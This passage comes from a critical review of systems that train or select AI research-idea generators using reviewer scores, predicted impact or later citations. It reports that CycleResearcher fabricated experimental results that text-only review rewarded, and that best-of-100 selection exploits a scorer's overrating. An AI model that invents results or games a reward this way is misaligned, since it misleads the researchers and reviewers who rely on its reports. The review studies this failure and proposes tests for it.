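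This training raised the average CycleReviewer score by only 0.24 points on a ten-point scale. The researchers then had the model write 100 papers at a time and kept the one that CycleReviewer scored highest, which raised the average much further. Three human experts rated ten papers chosen this way.

| Papers | CycleReviewer's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| CycleResearcher, without selection | 5.4 | not measured |
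| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 7.0 | 4.8 |
| The AI Scientist | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Accepted conference papers | 5.7 | 6.4 |

CycleReviewer scored CycleResearcher's selected papers well above accepted ones, while the experts scored them below the average ICLR submission, which got 5.5. The experts' scores for these papers were 2.2 points lower than CycleReviewer's. Strictness probably explains about a third of that difference, because the experts also scored papers from the AI Scientist, an earlier system built on prompted language models, 0.7 points lower than CycleReviewer did.

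Choosing the best of 100 papers may mostly find the ones that CycleReviewer overrates, which would explain the remaining gap. Ten papers are too few to measure the effect precisely. The experts also didn't rate any unselected papers, so the selected ones could still be somewhat better than average.

The experts preferred CycleResearcher's papers to the AI Scientist's and rated them higher for soundness (2.6 versus 2.2 on a four-point scale). But CycleResearcher had made up its results, whereas the AI Scientist turns its ideas into code. The experts read only the papers' main text, which doesn't reveal whether anyone ran an experiment. A reward based only on reviews of the text can therefore favor made-up results, even if the reviewers are human.

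### Choosing ideas with MIRAI

Li and Jacobson used predicted impact more cautiously, to choose among ideas rather than to train a generator. Their pipeline pairs an influential paper from 2016 to 2021 with a 2026 paper from the same field that MIRAI predicts will become influential. Claude Haiku 4.5 then writes a title and abstract that combine the two papers' contributions. After 32 such attempts, the pipeline selects the abstract with the highest impact predicted by MIRAI.

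Over 300 trials, GPT-5.4 rated the idea MIRAI selected above one produced without selection 48% of the time and below it 36% of the time, with the rest tied. But when Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced MIRAI at both stages, GPT-5.4 rated Haiku's selection above MIRAI's 62% of the time and below it 22% of the time. The largest difference was in technical soundness, where Haiku's selections scored 1.2 points higher out of ten.

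GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku may share preferences that human experts don't have, so this isn't proof that Haiku chose better ideas. MIRAI scored its choices above Haiku's 96% of the time, but it had selected them for their high scores, so this isn't evidence of quality. MIRAI also scored Haiku's choices above unselected ideas in 79% of trials, which suggests the two methods partly agree about what makes an idea promising.

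Li and Jacobson stopped at 32 candidates because they feared that a larger number would favour ideas with superficial features that the scorer rewards. If scores and quality are jointly normal, picking the highest of 32 scores improves quality by about 2.1 standard deviations times their correlation, or 0.4 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.2. The unmodified generator writes every candidate, so selection can't lead to the strange outputs that long training sometimes produces. But the best-of-100 papers show that selection can still favour ideas that the scorer mistakenly rates highly.

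### Scoring ideas against later papers

A language model's prediction is unnecessary if the developer can look up what happened to similar ideas. Jiang took this approach in HindSight, which restricts an idea generator to literature from before June 2023 and compares its ideas with 27,589 papers from the next 30 months. A paper matches an idea if an automated measure finds their texts similar enough. Each matching paper receives the score

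0.6 × (scaled citations) + 0.4 × (1 if it appeared at a leading conference, otherwise 0)

where scaled citations run from 0 for the least cited paper in the collection to 1 for the most cited. The idea gets the score of its best match, or 0 if it has none.

Jiang tested 200 ideas on ten AI topics, including alignment and safety. Half came from a system that searched earlier papers, and half from the same language model given only a topic name. The ideas based on earlier papers scored 0.297 on average, about 2.5 times the 0.119 of the others. A language model judge gave the two groups almost identical overall scores, 7.44 and 7.40 out of ten.

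The formula depends on citations less than its weights suggest. Because a few papers have very high citation counts, scaling leaves nearly all the others close to 0. If the most cited paper had 10,000 citations, a leading conference paper with 50 would score 0.403, while a preprint with 1,000 would score only 0.06. The median idea in the better group also scored 0.403, almost all of which must have come from the conference term. Most of the 2.5-fold gap between the groups comes from how often ideas had any match, which was 81% in the better group and 42% in the other.

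The judge could have missed a real difference in quality, as Jiang believes. But ideas based on existing papers may match later papers more often because they are more specific and use similar language. A measure that penalizes vagueness has some value, since vague ideas are usually less useful, but penalizing vagueness isn't the same as predicting impact.

Among the ideas based on earlier papers, HindSight scores correlated at −0.29 with the judge's novelty ratings. Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. But HindSight's formula could produce a negative correlation even if the novelty ratings were perfect, because it gives 0 to any idea that nobody else published within 30 months. Jiang acknowledges this bias towards conformity and accepts it as a trade-off.

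Jiang suggests using HindSight as a training reward, which would make the bias matter more. When other researchers independently pursue an idea, that is good evidence that it was feasible and interesting. But the field would have had that idea anyway, so an AI system adds little by proposing it. The reward would be lowest for ideas that only the system would have had, including the most valuable ones.

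The language model may also have been trained on some of the papers it was supposed to anticipate. Its training data ran to December 2023, six months past the cutoff for the literature, though Jiang treats those six months as a safety margin. Both groups of ideas came from the same model, so any leakage doesn't obviously explain the gap between them.

### Ideas that someone carried out

Tong and colleagues, Kale and colleagues, and Li and Jacobson used language models to judge all of their models' ideas and carried out none of them. Other researchers have carried out their models' ideas, though they mostly used different rewards.

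In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate proposals reconstructed from 2024 conference papers. They then measured how closely new proposals matched papers from 2025, without using citations. Graduate students with reviewing experience compared 60 of the proposals with ones derived from published papers. Each group of proposals won 25 comparisons, and 10 were ties.

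The researchers also implemented two of the model's proposals with the help of a coding agent. One, a new way of prompting a language model, raised accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 4.17%. The other, a method for merging models, gave consistent improvements. These results show that the model can produce workable ideas, but not that training made such ideas more common, because the researchers implemented no proposals from the untrained model for comparison.

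*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes a system closer to CycleResearcher. Its idea generator learned from reward models based on the reviews of 4,271 ICLR and NeurIPS papers, and other parts of the system then ran the experiments. The reported improvement over the starting method was 44.2%, compared with 39.7% for an earlier version that relied on prompting alone. The two runs used different language models, so the review-based training may not explain the difference.

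Running every idea as an experiment during training would stop a generator from earning rewards with invented results. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) tests this on machine learning problems, where the reward is the measured performance of each idea. Average performance rose during training, but the best performance did not, and the generator ended up proposing mostly two ideas. An algorithm that rewards ideas for beating their group's average favours modest ideas that reliably work over ambitious ones that usually fail. A citation reward could cause the same narrowing, and neither Tong and colleagues nor Kale and colleagues measured how varied their models' ideas remained.

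To test citation training directly, researchers could randomly sample ideas from one generator before and after training, carry them all out, and have experts rate the results without knowing which version proposed them. Detecting an improvement of 0.3 standard deviations with 80% probability would take about 175 projects from each version. AI agents could run many of the machine learning projects, but people would still have to judge whether the results of conceptual alignment research were right.
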